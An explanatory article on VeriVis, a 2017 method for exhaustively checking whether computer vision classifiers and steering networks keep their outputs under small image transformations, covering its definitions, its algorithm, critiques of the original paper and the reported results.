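# VeriVis: a 2017 method for verifying computer vision systems against realistic image changes

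## What VeriVis checks and what it counts as safe

VeriVis checks whether a computer vision system gives a stable answer when an image changes in an ordinary way, such as when the camera tilts or the light gets brighter. Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana, a group centred on Columbia University, posted it to the preprint server arXiv in December 2017. A user supplies one image, one kind of change and a range for that change. VeriVis runs the vision system on every distinct image the change can produce within that range and compares each answer with the answer for the unchanged image.

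Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "Eskimo dog", and the user wants to know whether rotating it by up to two degrees in either direction can change the label. VeriVis computes every distinct pixel grid that such a rotation can produce, which is a finite set, and runs the classifier on each one. If the classifier labels one of them "Siberian husky", that rotated image is a violation. If the label never changes, the photograph is a verified image, meaning that no rotation within that range will change this classifier's label for it. The guarantee does not cover a three-degree rotation or a photograph of a different dog.

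### From pixels to an answer

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that the group examined, takes a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the input is 268,203 numbers. A neural network passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights over a very large number of labelled examples until the outputs come close to the labels.

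VeriVis checks both classification and regression systems, and defines safety differently for each. A classifier's last layer gives a score to each label it knows, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection have a thousand labels. A regression system outputs a number instead of a label. For example, a steering network has the same kind of layers as a classifier, but it takes a frame from a car's front camera and outputs the angle at which to turn the wheel.

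Rotating a photograph of a dog by one degree changes many of its pixel values, but a person would still see the same dog. Ordinary training does not guarantee that an image classifier will still give the same label the highest score.

### Testing and verification

Testing means running a system on some inputs and looking for errors. Any error found is conclusive, but untried inputs may still cause errors. Verification aims to show that no error exists anywhere in a stated set of inputs. VeriVis does this by trying every input in the set. This approach resembles explicit-state model checking, a technique for ordinary software in which a tool visits every state a program can reach.

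This can fairly be called exhaustive testing. A later arXiv version of the paper added Linjie Zhu and Carl Vondrick as authors, and in May 2019 the group took the work to DeepTest, a workshop on testing and deep learning at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Montréal. The workshop programme lists the six authors' talk as "Large-Scale Exhaustive Testing of Visual Invariances", while Pei's publication list keeps the arXiv title, which has "verification" in it. Both "testing" and "verification" fit, because the method proves something about one image and one range of changes without reasoning about how the network works.

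### The gap in 2017

The standard way to judge a vision system was, and largely still is, to measure its accuracy on randomly chosen, labelled test images. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), Pei, Zhu and colleagues objected that random samples rarely contain the unusual cases where systems fail, so a system can score very well without being tested on them. Their example was a fatal Tesla crash in which the car's software did not detect a white truck against a bright sky.

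Researchers were already looking for errors with adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes, often invisible to a person, that make a network answer wrongly. The usual attack follows the network's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to push the output in a chosen direction. Pei and colleagues thought this assumed too strong an attacker for many settings, one who can alter every pixel at will. Tilting a camera or dimming a lamp doesn't require that much control, and such changes may happen without an attacker. Pei, Wang and colleagues also point out in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, their 2019 overview of the group's tools, that adversarial attacks look for the easiest error and do not try to find as many as possible.

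The group had built two testing tools. DeepXplore, from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, the percentage of a network's neurons that a set of test images activates. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers count how many of a program's statements their tests execute. That count is useless for a neural network because running the network on any single image executes all its code. DeepXplore uses gradients to alter an image so that it activates neurons the earlier tests did not, and it allows only realistic alterations, such as brightening every pixel by the same amount. DeepTest, a 2018 tool that shares its name with the workshop, applies the same measure to driving networks. It adds fog, rain and other changes to road scenes and keeps the combinations that raise coverage. Both tools found thousands of errors, but neither could show that it had found them all.

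Proofs of safety existed, but only for small networks. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and four colleagues published in 2017, translates a network and a safety requirement into logical and arithmetic constraints and has a solver search for a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the requirement holds. This is a white-box method, because the constraints contain the network's weights. It handled only about three hundred neurons, but the VeriVis group wanted to check image classifiers with many thousands. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), whose team included four of Reluplex's five authors, described the state of the art in formal verification as "limited to small systems".

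VeriVis avoids the size problem by treating the network as a black box. It needs only the system's answers, so it also works on a commercial service that accepts images over the internet and keeps its weights secret. The number of images to try depends on the transformation and the image's size, not on the network's size, though a bigger network usually takes longer to process each image. Of the group's five tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest search for errors, VeriVis checks exhaustively, and ReluVal and Neurify, both from 2018, return to white-box reasoning about the weights.

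### Why the requirements concern inputs and outputs

Verifying a system requires a specification of what it should do. For ordinary software, writing one is laborious but possible. A programmer whose program reads a file format, for example, can state the format's grammar and check that the program accepts exactly the files that obey it. But nobody knows how to write a full specification of correct steering, which Pei and colleagues say would amount to recreating the judgment of a human driver.

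Software engineers have an easier option, the safety property, which describes something a program must never do. In ordinary software, it usually concerns the program's internal state. For example, the length of a piece of text must never be negative. This approach does not work for a neural network, because its internal state consists of many neuron values, and even the network's designers could not say which combinations are dangerous.

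A designer can specify how two outputs should relate. The right steering angle for a stretch of road may be hard to specify, but it should not change much when the sun goes behind a cloud. Requirements of this kind also work outside vision. A speech recogniser should transcribe the same words over different background noise, and a malware detector should classify a program the same way after someone disguises its code without changing what it does. Such properties are easy to write, and even a partial list is worth checking.

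Every property relies on a human judgment that the right answer stays the same when the image changes, and that judgment can be wrong. A mirror image of a road that bends left is a road that bends right, so a steering network that gave the same angle for both would be dangerous. The judgment also depends on how large the change can be. If brightening may add up to 255 to every pixel value, the range includes a completely white image, and a classifier can't reasonably be expected to still find a dog in it.

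### The definitions

Pei and colleagues write *f* for the vision system and *x* for an image. *T*(*x*; *c*) is the image produced by applying the transformation *T* to *x* with parameter *c*. For rotation, *c* is the angle. *C* is the set of parameter values the user allows, such as all angles from −2 to 2 degrees. The property checker is a yes-or-no rule that compares the system's output on *T*(*x*; *c*) with its output on *x*. The system is locally safe on *x* if the checker returns yes for every *c* in *C*.

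For a classifier, let *f*(*x*, *k*) be the set of the *k* labels with the highest scores for *x*. The classifier is locally *k*-safe on *x* if, for every *c* in *C*,

*f*(*T*(*x*; *c*), 1) ⊆ *f*(*x*, *k*).

A classifier is *k*-safe on an image if its top label for every transformed version is among its top *k* labels for the original. The strictest setting, *k* = 1, requires the top label to stay the same. Larger values are more lenient, so a classifier that is 1-safe on an image is also 2-safe, 3-safe and so on.

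In one of the paper's examples, the classifier ResNet-50 ranked "Eskimo dog" first for a photograph of a dog, followed by Siberian husky, malamute, Norwegian elkhound and Pembroke, a breed of corgi. One change of contrast made it answer "Cardigan", the other breed of Welsh corgi. That label is not among the original five, so the result is a violation even at *k* = 5. If changes of contrast had moved the answer to "Siberian husky" but no further down the list, ResNet-50 would have been 2-safe on this photograph but not 1-safe.

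VeriVis allows slack because some mistakes matter less than others. The paper gives the example of a system that mistakes an Asian elephant for an African one. But *k* is a rather crude way to allow for this, because it depends on how the system ranks the labels and not on how alike the objects are. For another test photograph, the classifier VGG-16 ranked "pomegranate" first and "pizza" fourth. A change from "pomegranate" to "pizza" would therefore pass at *k* = 4, while the change from "Eskimo dog" to "corgi" fails even at *k* = 5. A hand-written list of acceptable substitutes for each label would fit the elephant example better. Pei and colleagues mention this option in the 2019 overview but say that none of their tools used it.

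For a system with a numerical output, the rule sets a limit *t* on how far the number may move. The system is locally *t*-safe on *x* if, for every *c* in *C*,

|*f*(*T*(*x*; *c*)) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *t*.

With *t* at five degrees, a network that steers two degrees left on the original frame may steer anywhere from seven degrees left to three degrees right on the altered ones. The steering angles for two altered frames can therefore differ by up to ten degrees without a violation, because the rule compares each only with the original. The failures in the paper are well outside the allowed range. Rambo, one of the top entries in a self-driving contest run by the online school Udacity, steered 0.1 degrees left on one frame and 25 degrees right on the same frame after a change in brightness.

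Adversarial examples fit the same scheme, with *T*(*x*; *c*) = *x* + *c*, where *c* is a grid of small numbers, one for each number in the image, and *C* limits their overall size. But there are many more images to check. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit can either stay the same or go up by one brightness level, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. That is far too many to try, so VeriVis is limited to transformations with one or two parameters.

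### Safe does not mean correct

Both definitions compare the system's output on a changed image with its output on the original, without using the true label. If a classifier calls a dog a toaster in the original photograph and at every angle in the range, it is 1-safe on that image and the image counts as verified. A program that labeled every image "toaster" would pass every such check. Conversely, if a classifier mislabels the original but labels a slightly rotated copy correctly, the correct answer counts as a violation. The one-line description of VeriVis in the 2019 overview, which has all the rotated images keeping the same "correct" label, therefore slightly overstates what the method checks. The fuller account of the properties later in the overview uses the system's own prediction.

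A practical advantage of needing no true label is that VeriVis can use any photograph, including unlabelled ones. DeepTest instead compares the steering angle on an altered frame with a human-supplied angle for the original frame, and reports an error when the squared difference exceeds a set multiple of the network's average squared error on unaltered frames. That catches a network that is consistently wrong, but only where someone has recorded the right answer. A *t*-safety result is best read alongside ordinary test accuracy, which measures whether predictions match the true labels.

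### One image or all of them

A system is globally *k*-safe or *t*-safe if it is locally safe on every possible image. VeriVis does not attempt to show this, and for some transformations it is undesirable. For example, if a classifier is globally 1-safe for brightening, with pixel values capped at 255, then adding one to every pixel of any image must leave its label unchanged. Repeating this step 255 times turns any image pure white, so the classifier must give every image the same label. A useful version of global safety would have to cover only realistic images, and there is no agreed definition of which images count as realistic.

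Pei and colleagues argue in the overview that guarantees on individual images should "hopefully" carry over to unseen images, because machine learning already assumes that what a network learns from representative data will carry over to new data of the same kind. This seems reasonable for rates. If a third of a large random sample is locally safe, then roughly a third of similar images probably are too, but we can't infer from this whether a particular new image, such as the next camera frame, is locally safe.

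Local safety is a weaker requirement, but for rotation it still seems impossible to check by trying each value, because it must hold for every real number between −2 and 2, all of which are in *C*.

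## How an infinite range of changes becomes a finite list

Angles that are very close together usually give the same image. Rotation moves each pixel, but pixels can sit only at whole-number positions, so the software rounds each new position to the nearest one. Turning a small image by 1 degree or by 1.0001 degrees will usually send every pixel to the same place, so the vision system receives the same numbers. VeriVis needs to try only one angle from each group that gives the same image. Brightness works the same way, because pixel values are whole numbers too.

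### Positions and values

Pei and colleagues split every transformation into two functions. The first, dependent pixels (DP), takes a pixel at (*i*, *j*) and a parameter *c* and lists the positions linked to that pixel. The second, the dependence function (DF), computes the new pixel value from the values at those positions. Brightening by *c* leaves every pixel in place, so DP returns (*i*, *j*) itself and DF adds *c*. For rotation, DP handles the change of position and DF copies the value unchanged. For a blur, DP returns a square of neighbours and DF averages their values.

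Both functions can return only whole numbers within fixed limits, and one or two parameters control all the pixels together. This keeps the list far shorter than it would be for adversarial examples, where each pixel can change separately.

The paper's Definition 1 defines critical parameter values as a finite increasing sequence *c*₁, *c*₂, … such that for any *c* between two neighbours *c*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ₊₁, the image *T*(*x*; *c*) is identical to *T*(*x*; *c*ᵢ) or to *T*(*x*; *c*ᵢ₊₁). Testing every value on this list therefore covers all values between the first and the last. The list must also reach both ends of the user's range, though the definition omits this requirement.

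Algorithm 1 builds the list:

1. Start with an empty list and take each pixel in turn.
2. Go through every position to which DP can send that pixel within the user's range. For each position, work backwards to a value of *c* that sends the pixel there, and add it to the list.
3. Do the same for every value that DF can give.
4. Sort the list.

Many values of *c* send a pixel to the same position, so in step 2 the algorithm picks one of them at random.

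### The twelve transformations

The paper covers twelve transformations in three groups. Convolutions recompute each pixel from a square window around it, taking the average, the median, the minimum (erosion) or the maximum (dilation). Point transformations change each pixel value independently of the others. Geometric transformations move pixels, except for occlusion, which pastes a fixed patch over part of the image.

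The table gives the paper's growth rates and the largest number of settings for a 224 by 224 pixel image. O(*n*) means the number of settings grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, and O(1) means it does not depend on the image's size.

| Group | Transformation | Stated growth | Range tried | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Average smoothing | O(*n*) | window of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 |
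| Convolution | Median smoothing | O(*n*) | window of 2 to 10, odd sizes only | 4 |
| Convolution | Erosion | O(*n*) | window of 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Convolution | Dilation | O(*n*) | window of 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Point | Contrast | O(1) | multiply by 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 |
| Point | Brightness | O(1) | add −100 to 100 | 200 |
| Geometric | Occlusion | O(*n*) | any position of the patch | 33,856 |
| Geometric | Rotation | O(*n*²) | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 |
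| Geometric | Shear | O(*n*³) | slants of −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 |
| Geometric | Scale | O(*n*²) | factors of 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 |
| Geometric | Translation | O(*n*) | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 |
| Geometric | Reflection | O(1) | three directions | 3 |

Shear, scale and translation each have two parameters, one horizontal and one vertical, so their lists contain pairs of values. The ranges for shear and scale extend only one per cent either way, but they still produce the longest lists.

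### Rotating nine pixels

The worked example and the checks after it are calculations made here, apart from the figures credited to the paper.

When an image of three by three pixels is rotated by an angle θ about its middle pixel, at (0, 0), the pixel at (1, 0) moves to (cos θ, sin θ). At 30° its vertical position reaches 0.5, and its rounded position switches from (1, 0) to (1, 1). At 60° its horizontal position falls below 0.5, and its rounded position switches to (0, 1). The corner pixel at (1, 1) is farther from the centre and switches sooner. Its horizontal position, cos θ − sin θ, falls below 0.5 at about 24.3°, which sends it to (0, 1), and below −0.5 at about 65.7°, which sends it to (−1, 1).

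By symmetry, the other edge and corner pixels switch at the same angles. A quarter turn therefore has four switching angles, and a full turn has sixteen. If all nine pixels have different values, each of the sixteen intervals between these angles gives one distinct image.

Between 24.3° and 30°, the corner pixels have moved and the edge pixels have not, so each corner pixel lands on an edge pixel and leaves its old place empty. OpenCV, the image-processing library that VeriVis uses, avoids such holes by looking up where in the old image each pixel of the new image came from. For a square image turned about its centre, the switching angles are the same with both methods. At 28°, each corner of the new image shows a copy of a neighbouring edge pixel.

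For rotation, the paper gives a formula for the angle that takes a pixel from (*i*, *j*) to a crossing point (*i*′, *j*′):

*c* = arccos[(*ij* + *i*′*j*′) / (√(*i*² + *j*²) √(*i*′² + *j*′²))].

This formula contains a mistake. The cosine of the angle between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so the numerator should be *ii*′ + *jj*′. In the paper's own example, (1, 0) moves to (√3/2, 1/2). Both lengths are 1 and the dot product is √3/2, so the correct angle is 30°, but the printed formula gives arccos(√3/4), or about 64.3°. Pei and colleagues kept the formula in their December 2022 revision. It is probably a misprint, because the number of angles in the paper is close to what the correct geometry predicts.

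### Counting the switching angles

A pixel at (*x*, *y*), measured from the centre, crosses about |*x*| + |*y*| rounding boundaries for each radian of rotation. Over a square image with sides of *m* pixels, these crossings add up to *m*³/2 per radian. Each pixel shares its switching angles with the three others that a quarter, half and three-quarter turn would put in its place, so dividing by four leaves *m*³/8 distinct angles per radian. The range from −2° to 2° is 0.0698 radians, which gives

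*m*³ × 0.0698 / 8.

For *m* = 224 this is about 98,000, compared with 95,496 in the paper. The estimate is slightly high partly because some pixels on the same line through the centre also share switching angles. Removing those duplicates lowers it by four or five per cent, to slightly below the paper's figure. For images of 299 and 100 pixels a side, the simple formula gives about 233,000 and 8,700, compared with the paper's 225,552 and 8,370. It is less accurate for the 192 by 256 frames of the steering network Rambo, where it gives about 130,000 after adjusting for the rectangle's weaker symmetry, compared with 106,722 in the paper.

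The paper's introduction gives the figure 95,496 for a 299-pixel image, which contradicts the paper's table of counts. The revised version drops that sentence.

For square images, the number of rotations grows as *m*³, more slowly than the stated O(*n*²), which is O(*m*⁴). The stated rate is a valid but loose upper limit because it counts every position in the image for each pixel, whereas the number of positions a pixel passes through as it moves round a circle is only proportional to *m*. In their 2019 overview, Pei and colleagues give an even looser limit of *n*³ angles.

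The paper's estimate for shear is similarly higher than necessary. A horizontal shear slides each row sideways by an amount that depends on the row's height, so all the pixels in a row switch together, but the paper counts each one separately. Without that extra factor, the number of pairs grows as *n*² rather than *n*³. The paper's own counts fit *n*². Going from 224 to 299 pixels a side raises the number of shears from 250,000 to 810,000, which is the factor of 3.2 that *n*² growth predicts, while *n*³ growth predicts 5.7.

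Mathematicians had worked out the rotation case over a decade before VeriVis, in work that Pei and colleagues do not cite. In *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, Nouvel and Rémila called the switching angles "hinge angles" and proved that the rounded image stays constant between consecutive hinge angles. They also showed that, for pixels within a distance *r* of the centre, a full turn has fewer than 8*r*³ hinge angles. The corner of a square image is about 0.71*m* from the centre, so their limit is about 2.8*m*³, which is above the estimate of 0.79*m*³ that the formula here gives for a full turn.

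The lists grow quickly for more complex camera movements. Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images*, found that the number of distinct results from combining rotation and translation grows as *m*⁹. For projective transformations, which include the distortion from viewing a flat surface at a slant, they cite a growth rate of *m*²⁴. VeriVis handles combinations by pairing every value on one list with every value on the other, so the number of combinations for rotation and translation grows only as *m*⁵. This covers every possible result if the software rounds after each step, but it misses some images if the camera turns and shifts at once and the software rounds only at the end.

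### Where the list can miss an image

Algorithm 1 picks one random angle for each position a pixel can take, so it can miss a short interval of angles. In the nine-pixel example, rotations between 24.3° and 30° move the corner pixels but not the edge pixels. The algorithm finds that combination only if one of its random angles falls in this 5.7-degree interval. The angle it picks for an edge pixel staying in place can be anywhere from −30° to 30°, and the angle for a corner pixel moving to its next position can be anywhere from 24.3° to 65.7°. If every angle in each range is equally likely, the angles picked for all nine pixels miss the interval more than a third of the time.

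The group's program probably did not work this way. For a 224-pixel image, random choices would produce over 400,000 different angles, because symmetric pixels would no longer share angles. The paper's count of 95,496 is much closer to the number of exact switching angles, which the arccos formula is meant to calculate.

Testing only the exact switching angles can miss the interval between 24.3° and 30°. At exactly 30°, the pixel at (1, 0) has a height of 0.5 and the opposite pixel has a height of −0.5. Under the usual rule that halves round up, these become 1 and 0, so the first pixel has moved and its opposite has not. The resulting image is a hybrid that differs from the images just below and just above 30°. A similar hybrid appears at 24.3°, where only two of the four corners have moved. Neither hybrid matches the image between the two angles, so the list fails Definition 1. On a real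 computer, tiny arithmetic errors may push each calculated angle slightly above or below its exact value. The program then misses an interval whenever the angle at its lower end comes out too low and the angle at its upper end comes out too high.

Testing one angle inside each interval, such as the midpoint between neighbouring switching angles, fixes both problems with almost no extra computation. An angle whose sine and cosine are both fractions is even safer, because Nouvel and Rémila proved that such an angle is never a hinge angle and so cannot produce a tie. The angle with sine 8/17 and cosine 15/17, about 28.1°, lies inside the short interval of the nine-pixel example. The hybrids remain untested, but each occurs at only one exact angle.

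The list of contrast changes may be incomplete, depending on how the software rounds. The paper lists every ratio *b*/*a* of two pixel values as a critical multiplier. This list is complete if the software drops the fraction after multiplying, because a pixel of value *a* then first reaches *b* at exactly *b*/*a*. If the software rounds to the nearest whole number, the pixel changes from *b* to *b* + 1 at (*b* + ½)/*a*, and the list misses some images. For example, no ratio of pixel values lies between 254/255 and 1, but multiplying by 0.997 and rounding lowers every value above 166 by one and leaves the rest unchanged. In an ordinary photograph, this gives an image that neither 254/255 nor 1 produces. The paper does not state which kind of rounding the program used.

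These gaps matter because the VeriVis guarantee is that no violation exists. Neighbouring images on the list differ in only a few pixels, or by one brightness level, so a vision system that handles both correctly will usually handle the missing image between them too. However, testing a dense sample already provides that level of assurance, and it doesn't rule out a violation in the gaps.

### When pixel values blend

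The reasoning so far applies when each new pixel copies the nearest old one. Image software more often uses bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. The weights change continuously with the angle, so the image can change even when every pixel's rounded position stays the same.

Pei and colleagues do not say in either version of the paper which mode they used. Their description of rotation, in which DF copies values unchanged, fits nearest-pixel rounding. But OpenCV's function for rotating images uses bilinear interpolation by default, so a programmer has to select the nearest-pixel mode.

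Bilinear interpolation still gives a finite number of images, because the averages are rounded to whole numbers, but the list is much longer and depends on the photograph. As a 224-pixel image rotates from −2° to 2°, its pixels move about 300,000 pixel widths in total. If neighbouring pixels differ by ten brightness levels in each of the three colours, the image changes around nine million times. The number may be smaller in practice, because OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* page for version 3.3.0 defines an interpolation table with 32 steps, which suggests that the library rounds positions to the nearest thirty-second of a pixel. That would give about three million angles, still over thirty times the paper's count.

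If the group did use the default mode with the nearest-pixel list, its rotation results cover only a sample of angles and are not a proof. The sampled angles are very dense over most of the range, with an average spacing of 0.00004 degrees, but there are none within about a quarter of a degree of zero, because no pixel's rounded position switches there in a 224-pixel image. A blended image changes throughout that gap, which is about an eighth of the whole range. Covering the gap would require a longer list or one of the later white-box methods that bound all the blended images at once.

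### Running time

The group ran VeriVis on a laptop with a four-core processor and an Nvidia GTX 1070 graphics card. They reported times for the two slowest networks, the classifier VGG-19 and Rambo. Checking one photograph against one transformation took from 0.3 seconds (average smoothing on Rambo) to 1,863.5 seconds, or about 31 minutes (shear on VGG-19). Rotation took about 12 minutes on VGG-19 and 4 minutes on Rambo.

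These times depend on batching, or giving the network many images at once so that the graphics card can process them in parallel. Batching cut the time per image from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds for VGG-19 (17.6 times faster) and from 33.6 to 0.17 milliseconds for Rambo (197.6 times faster). Without it, the rotation check on VGG-19 would take nearly three hours per photograph.

Pei and colleagues say that running the network takes much longer than transforming the images. This is consistent with their figures for VGG-19, where processing 95,496 images at 5.9 milliseconds each accounts for about 560 of the 714.5 seconds. It is not consistent with those for Rambo, which should need only 18 seconds to process 106,722 rotated frames at 0.17 milliseconds each, because the check took 242 seconds. Either preparing the images took most of that time or the batching figure is incomplete.

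Commercial services were far slower because each image had to travel over the internet. Google's took about 0.9 seconds per image, and the group put the price at a tenth of a cent per query. A full rotation check of one photograph would have taken a day and cost about $95, so the group tested these services only on transformations with shorter lists.

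## What the tests found in fifteen vision systems

Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on ten neural networks and on five commercial services, from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Six of the networks were ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, VGG-19, MobileNet, Xception, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. On unaltered photographs, the error rate for their top label ranged from 21 per cent (Xception) to 29.5 per cent (VGG-16). The other four networks predicted steering angles for road scenes from the Udacity contest. One was Rambo, and the other three (Dave-orig, Dave-norminit and Dave-dropout) were open-source versions of a single Nvidia design.

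For each system and transformation, the group averaged the number of violations over ten images. They set *k* = 1, so any change in the top label counted as a violation, and *t* = 0.1 for steering. The paper gives no unit for *t*, but it was probably radians, which would make the limit about 5.7 degrees. If the limit were 0.1 degrees, almost any change to a frame should cause a violation, but Dave-dropout averaged only 7.6 violations per frame over 10,000 changes of scale.

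Most of the geometric changes were very small. On a 224-pixel photograph, the largest rotation (2 degrees) moves the middle of an edge by about four pixels, and the largest shear (0.01) or change of scale (1 per cent) moves it by about one. The lighting changes were much larger. Adding 100 to every pixel value turns everything above 155 into pure white, and contrast ranged from half to double. The length of the occlusion list implies a patch about 40 pixels wide, covering 3 per cent of a 224-pixel photograph.

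### How often the answers changed

Inception-v3 averaged 45,642.8 rotation violations per photograph and VGG-16 averaged 8,782.8. Part of the difference is because Inception-v3 takes larger images, which have more distinct rotations to try. Its violations were 20 per cent of 225,552 settings, and VGG-16's were 9 per cent of 95,496. The table also gives the paper's other counts as percentages of the settings on each list.

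| System | Contrast | Brightness | Occlusion | Rotation | Shear | Scale | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 9 | 0.3 | 9 | 14 |
| VGG-19 | 11 | 21 | 5 | 27 | 25 | 1 | 12 |
| MobileNet | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Xception | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 49 |
| Inception-v3 | 21 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 22 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 19 | 5 |
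| Rambo | 37 | 45 | 0.2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dave-orig | 35 | 18 | 40 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| Dave-norminit | 57 | 40 | 8 | 21 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Dave-dropout | 18 | 28 | 29 | 4 | 10 | 0.08 | 31 |

The contrast percentages may be too low. The paper's total of 32,512 contrast settings equals the number of pairs of unequal pixel values whose ratio lies between 0.5 and 2, so it counts equal ratios such as 1/2 and 2/4 separately. Only about 20,000 of the ratios are distinct. If the program skipped the repeats, Dave-norminit failed at more than 90 per cent of the contrast settings tested.

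Ten images are too few to rank the systems. VGG-16's average of 20,863 scale violations, for example, could come from a single photograph that failed at 85 per cent of the settings while the other nine passed at every setting. The paper does not report how much the counts varied between photographs, or whether every system received the same ten. One repeated measurement suggests that the averages are noisy, as Dave-orig averaged 1,207 rotation violations in the main results and 1,360.5 in a later experiment over the same range.

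The results show that small changes can cause large errors. MobileNet labeled a photograph "stage", with several musical instruments next on its list, but labeled it "jellyfish" after a rotation of at most two degrees. Dave-orig steered 4 degrees right on one frame and 44 degrees right after the program pasted a patch over part of it. The 40-degree difference is about seven times the limit if *t* was in radians.

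Some violations were much milder than others. Raising *k* from 1 to 2 sharply reduced MobileNet's violations, which means many of the changed answers were the network's second choice for the original photograph. Further increases had less effect. On Dave-orig, violations fell more evenly as *t* increased.

Widening the range of rotations tested on Dave-orig from 2 to 3 degrees in either direction raised the average number of violations from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1. The wider range includes about 50% more angles, so if the frames were the same in both tests, more than half of the added angles caused violations.

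For average smoothing on one photograph, MobileNet tended to fail whenever the window was wider than six pixels. But for brightness, the failing settings followed no obvious pattern, so a tester who tried only the darkest and brightest versions could miss failures in between.

### The commercial services

The group tested the services on only seven transformations: the four convolutions, brightness, occlusion and reflection. They left out rotation because it was too slow and expensive to check. Testing it on ten photographs with each of the five services would have cost about $95 a photograph, or nearly $4,800 in total, and would have taken about six weeks if they sent one query at a time.

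But the number of queries needed does not fully explain the selection. The group left out translation, which needs only 400 queries, and included occlusion, which needs 33,856 for a 224-pixel photograph. They may have tried fewer patch positions on the services, so those occlusion counts cannot safely be converted to percentages.

For brightness, the average number of violations out of 200 settings was 100.5 for Microsoft, 81.9 for Google, 52.5 for Amazon, 44 for IBM and 25.4 for Clarifai. The six ImageNet classifiers averaged between 21.6 and 43. Four of the five services averaged more violations than any of the classifiers, although IBM's average was only just above their range.

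But a changed top tag is not always an error. An ImageNet classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while these services return several tags that can all be true. Google's tags for one photograph were "spider", "arachnid", "invertebrate", "tangle web spider" and "arthropod". If brightening the photograph moved "arachnid" into first place, VeriVis would record a violation even though both tags were correct.

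The paper's example for this photograph is more serious because erosion changed the top tag to "water". Other examples are harder to judge. Amazon's top tag for one photograph changed from "belt" to "architecture", which could be a fair description, since the original tags included "lobby" and "reception". Clarifai's top tag changed from "scissors" to "business" after blurring, and "work" was already among its tags.

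None of the new tags in the paper's five examples was among the original top five, so these would be violations even at *k* = 5. But the group reported the services' counts only for *k* = 1 and did not use a list of acceptable substitutes, so we can't tell how many of Microsoft's 100.5 brightness violations were errors and how many were switches between correct tags. A service with many overlapping tags could look less stable than one with few, even if both recognised objects equally well.

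### The 31.7 per cent of images without a violation

According to the paper's abstract, VeriVis verified its safety properties for an average of 31.7 per cent of the test images. This figure is the mean of four results for one network, MobileNet, on 100,000 ImageNet test photographs: 28.5 per cent for median smoothing, 31.0 per cent for dilation, 32.8 per cent for reflection and 34.6 per cent for erosion. Each transformation was tested with only three or four settings.

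A similar experiment with rotation would have been impractical, because checking 100,000 photographs would take more than two years at the speed the group measured for VGG-19. Pei and colleagues say that the share of verified images falls as the list of settings gets longer, but they give no percentages for rotation, shear or scale. A user therefore cannot infer from the 31.7 per cent figure how often a classifier's answer would stay the same under every rotation of up to two degrees.

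Pei and colleagues compare the verified shares with MobileNet's ordinary accuracy of 70.7 per cent. The two measure different things, because an image can be verified even if its label is wrong, as long as the label never changes. The gap still means that for at least 42 per cent of the photographs, MobileNet's original label was correct and some amount of median smoothing changed it.

Some of these changes were harsh. The widest median window was nine pixels across, which removes a lot of fine detail from a 224-pixel photograph, and two of the three reflections turn the picture upside down. A person could still recognise most of the objects, but MobileNet's training may have included few upside-down photographs. So the low pass rate doesn't mean that MobileNet was equally fragile under mild blurring or a left-to-right reflection.

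### Exhaustive search against gradient search

The group also compared VeriVis with the gradient search from their earlier tool, described in *DeepXplore* (2017). They used both to look for brightness violations in MobileNet and Dave-orig, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many.

This ratio compares the total number of violations each method found, and a single image can have many. In the main results, VeriVis found an average of 23.2 brightness violations per photograph for MobileNet and 35.6 per frame for Dave-orig. Dividing these by 64.8, the largest ratio, gives about 0.4 and 0.5, so gradient search would still have found roughly one violation for every two or three images. A large difference in counts is unsurprising because VeriVis records every failing setting, while a gradient search follows one path towards a failure. A developer who wants to know whether a photograph can fail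 at all would learn more from comparing the number of photographs for which each method finds a violation.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, made that comparison in the same month. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image's width or height, and measured how often a classifier still gave the correct label. Their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 were:

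| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change to the image | 76.0% |
| One random change | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 changes on a grid | 31.4% |

Gradient search was barely better than a single random change and much worse than ten. The grid lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, about 3.5 times the drop from gradient search, which is a substantial advantage but far smaller than 64.8-fold.

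Engstrom and colleagues explained the weakness of gradient search by plotting the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, against the angle and shift. The plots had many low peaks. Gradient search climbs towards a nearby peak and can stop there, even if another angle would produce a much larger loss. The angles that fooled the ImageNet network also formed groups with safe angles between them, much like the scattered brightness failures that VeriVis found.

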